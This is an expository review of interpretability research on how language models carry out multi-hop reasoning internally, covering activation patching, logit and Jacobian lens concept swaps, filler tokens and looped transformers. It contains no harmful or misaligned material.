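A model can complete "The capital of Picasso's home country is" by recalling that Picasso came from Spain and then that Spain's capital is Madrid. Researchers call Spain the *bridge entity*. It appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the answer depends on Spain, an experimenter can patch in a hidden state from a second prompt, "The currency of Lego's home country is". If the patch carries over Denmark and nothing else, the model should answer "Copenhagen", which is wrong for both prompts. If it still answers "Madrid", the experimenter may have patched the wrong place, or the model may have used a shortcut. Picasso's *Guernica* hangs in Madrid, so a model could link Picasso to Madrid without going through Spain.

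*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews the early work on two-hop questions. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that models identify the bridge entity internally, but found weaker evidence that they then use it. In 2025, Yang and colleagues extended the work with controls for shortcuts. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) located the bridge in early layers and the second hop in later ones. Copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones gave the model another chance to use the bridge, and corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

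### Finding the right state

A model with 60 layers has 1,200 hidden states on a 20-token prompt, while a typical Coconut model has six latent steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a model with the logit lens. In that model, the bridge is readable by layer 5 at the word for the first relation, and the final answer becomes more probable in higher layers at the word for the second relation.

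The right place to patch also differs between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for the rhyme a model plans for the second line of a couplet. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word of the first line redirects the rhyme, but patching the line break after it has no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves to the line break around layer 30. An experimenter who patched only the line break would wrongly conclude that Qwen doesn't plan its rhymes. Trying every site risks the opposite error, because a few will seem to work by chance. Choosing the site on one set of prompts and testing it on another is safer.

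On longer multi-hop questions, the final answer can become readable at an earlier layer than a bridge entity that leads to it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. They copied hidden states into a placeholder in a new prompt and prompted the model to describe them. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name only at layer 5.6. They found no such inversion on two-hop questions.

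Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. But an answer that can be read from early layers could also be a guess based on the question's wording. They corrupted hidden states and measured how much the right answer's probability fell, which shows whether a hidden state matters but not which fact it holds.

### Known facts that models fail to combine

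Liu and colleagues' results also show how often models fail to combine facts they can recall. When Llama 3 8B could recall every fact a question required, it correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop ones. For GPT-J, the figures were 44% and 19%. Patching the bridge can't show much on a question the model gets wrong. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model made two hops either, because earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite found that models still answered some of these questions after the first fact was removed.

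Performance also depends on the kind of fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a simple two-hop question about birth years, and most stayed near random guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, began to do better, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

### Swapping one concept for another

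Anthropic's July 2026 study has the most extensive swaps of this kind. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for hidden states that make a model likely to say a particular word now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated how a small change in the hidden state at position $t$ shifts the final layer's state at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

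$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The *Jacobian lens* multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$ before applying the logit lens. The plain logit lens assumes that all layers represent words in the same way, and $J_\ell$ corrects for differences between layers. The Jacobian lens also gives each vocabulary word its own direction at each layer.

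Gurnee and colleagues swapped two concepts by measuring how strongly the hidden state points along each concept's direction and exchanging the two values. A state with strength 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant" has 1 and 5 after the swap, and the rest of the vector stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the swap it answered 6.

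Across 50 two-hop prompts, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer, 8, so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answers, with a gap of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the bridge before it has the answer.

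They also estimated each bridge's representation without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same bridge in different ways. They split this average into a part built from at most 25 word directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts:

| What they swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 60% |
| The part built from word directions | 61% |
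| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word-direction part held at its normal value | 6% |

The part built from word directions accounts for only 10–15% of the variance but most of the causal effect, so a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its influence. Because the swaps covered every position and many layers, they show that the bridge matters but not exactly where.

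In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts about different properties, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The model gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. The swap worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may store them in directions that don't match the number words, and a failed swap doesn't show which.

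### Tasks that don't depend on these states

In their clearest comparison, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states.

| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
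| Does the language change partway through? | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all these tasks, but only some answers depended on it. So a large commercial model, like models with latent steps, can contain readable information that its answer doesn't depend on, and this can differ between tasks even when the model and passage are the same.

In another test, the model had to break lines at a consistent width, which requires some count of characters. No count was readable while it did this, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, the count became readable, and the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65.

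Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version of this ablation cut accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero. Performance also dropped sharply on translation, analogies and open trivia questions, but hardly changed on sentiment classification and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. On GSM8K, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

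They interpret the pattern as a difference between flexible and automatic processing, but answer format could also explain it. MMLU and open trivia both require recall, but only MMLU supplies answer options, and Jin and colleagues found that giving options on GSM8K made Coconut depend less on its latent steps. Asking the same trivia questions with and without options would distinguish between these explanations. The measurements don't depend on the comparison with a "global workspace" in the brain. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, finds the method significant whether or not that analogy holds.

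### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5", placed between a question and its answer. They resemble pause tokens, but the model has not been specially trained to use them. Brauer and colleagues write that researchers in 2023 found no benefit from filler tokens in commercial models, but that 300 counting tokens later raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

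They measured the effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Find a letter in a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

When DeepSeek correctly answered questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon?" (74 + 6 = 80), the logit lens showed the first number at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in late layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the sum wasn't, so the model had apparently recalled the facts but failed to add them.

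Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. The right values were among the top two decoded tokens in 35–85% of cases, depending on the task and model. A second language model that saw the top 50 tokens identified the right values in 82–94% of cases. Much of that improvement came from context, such as the names of elements in the list. When the list was reduced to numbers, the second model's success rate on DeepSeek's two-number sums fell from 82.3% to 36.4%.

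One experiment tested whether the answer depends on the filler by transplanting the cached keys and values at the filler positions from one question into another. The two questions added the same number to different recalled facts. With 100 dots, the donor question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the transplant changed 34.7% of answers, but only 6.4% became the donor's, so most of the changes were other errors. The filler may matter more than these low rates suggest, because the model could still read the original question directly.

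Since both questions add the same number, the filler might have carried the donor's finished sum instead of its fact. The results for two-number sums make this less likely. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable moved the donor's answer up 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler and 12 for the other 41 positions. The sum becomes readable only near the end. A more direct test would use two questions that add different numbers.

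*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested how filler affects 13 models' accuracy on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 points, but the effect depended heavily on the model, the task and the kind of filler. In Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds helped with counting variables and none helped with nested arithmetic. On multiplication, the kinds that lowered accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples raised it most when examples were included. When the filler was a list of words, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% to near zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

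Baherwani and colleagues also patched hidden states from a run with a helpful filler (animal names) into a run with a less helpful one (Fibonacci numbers). Patching layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy on variable counting, but patching a single position wasn't enough. This locates the benefit in the hidden states but doesn't show what they contain.

On multiplication without examples, filler helped even when the experimenters stopped it from attending to the question, so the benefit can't have come from calculations about the particular numbers. A gain from filler is weak evidence of hidden reasoning unless someone also changes the filler's content, as Brauer and colleagues did.

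### Models that repeat the same layers

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same layers several times for each token. This adds depth at each position, while Coconut's steps make the sequence longer, as *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. It works as follows:

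$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The model's first two layers encode the text. The next four layers repeatedly update a state that starts as random noise, and two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next word. With 32 repetitions, the text passes through the equivalent of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Each repetition also receives the encoded text, so by design the question can affect it directly, not just through earlier repetitions.

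Running fewer repetitions is a kind of removal test, and it needs a fair baseline for the same reasons as in Coconut. Geiping and colleagues trained a twin that passes through the middle layers only once, and compared the two after 180 billion tokens of training:

| Model | SciQ (science facts) | GSM8K with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, 32 repetitions | 80.6% | 9.0% |
| Looped, cut to one repetition | 54.1% | 0.0% |
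| Twin with a single pass | 73.2% | 1.8% |

Cutting the repetitions lowers the model's SciQ score by 26.5 points, but the twin scores only 7.4 points below the model with all its repetitions. Much of the loss therefore comes from stopping a model that had learned to rely on more repetitions. On GSM8K, the twin's gap remains large relative to the scores.

A looped model can also learn to ignore its loop. In one failed training run, the model learned early to ignore the incoming state, so its predictions were equally good with one repetition and with 32. Changing the normalisation and lowering the learning rate fixed this.

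Repeating layers doesn't replace written reasoning in Huginn. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that when the model answered GSM8K problems directly, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four repetitions to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. On one-digit sums, the intermediate and final results became readable at about the same time, so there was little sign of one step following another. However, Lu and colleagues only read the model's hidden states and didn't change them.

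### Changes that later repetitions undo

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated Anthropic's swaps on Huginn, Ouro (which runs 48 layers four times) and Qwen3.6-27B (an ordinary model). On two-hop prompts, the swap worked in 52% of cases in Qwen, 29% in Ouro and 6% in Huginn. Huginn answered only 28% of these prompts correctly without any swap, so its low swap rate is weak evidence of how it reasons.

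In Ouro, the result depended on which repetitions they changed. These figures come from the 192 trials with different properties of a concept:

| Repetitions changed | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

When a swap at repetition 2 failed, the new answer had typically risen to seventh place by the end of that repetition. Later repetitions then recomputed the original answer from the question, returning it to first place while the new answer fell to 44th. Swaps at repetition 4 failed because the original answer was already firmly in first place. Changing one repetition at a time therefore understates how much the answer depends on the repetitions together, as single-step edits do in Coconut.

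The number of directions removed also matters. Removing one concept's direction at repetition 2 changed none of Ouro's 42 correct answers. Removing ten directions left six of them correct, whereas removing ten random directions left at least 87% intact.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that Huginn's state soon approaches a fixed cycle, as do the states of two of the other three looped models they tested, while Ouro's keeps drifting. Wang and Reid tested whether Huginn's late repetitions still affect its answer by replacing the encoded question partway through with one from a similar prompt. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the change came at repetition 12 of 16. The late repetitions were evidently still recomputing the answer from the question, and they could override the answer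 from earlier ones. The 30 trials used only three pairs of short prompts, so harder questions might need more repetitions.

### Comparing these models with Coconut and CODI

Coconut's answers on ProsQA barely depend on its latent steps, but this is weak evidence about whether a large model uses its bridge entities. The Coconut models were trained on thousands of similar puzzles, while Claude and DeepSeek had much broader training and have no separate latent steps that they could learn to bypass. Their shortcuts are also more likely to come from associations between names, like Picasso and Madrid, than from the layout of an artificial puzzle.

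The arithmetic results may not hold for larger models either. When Claude Opus 4.5 completes "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of a single forward pass, and patching confirms the order. A model that can do this needs latent steps less than GPT-2 does for a short word problem.

Larger models might still use latent steps on harder problems, but existing training methods haven't scaled well. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that earlier latent methods fall behind written reasoning above a billion parameters, and that the gap grows with size. Their method, LOTUS, refines a block of latent positions together over several loops and gives each position a word of the written solution as its target. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scores within a point of written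 reasoning on GSM8K. The solution is readable in the latent states because the model was trained to put it there, so researchers would still need a swap to show that the answer depends on it. Testing whether reliance on latent steps changes with scale would require problems just beyond what each model can solve in one pass, because a fixed test like GSM8K is easier for larger models.
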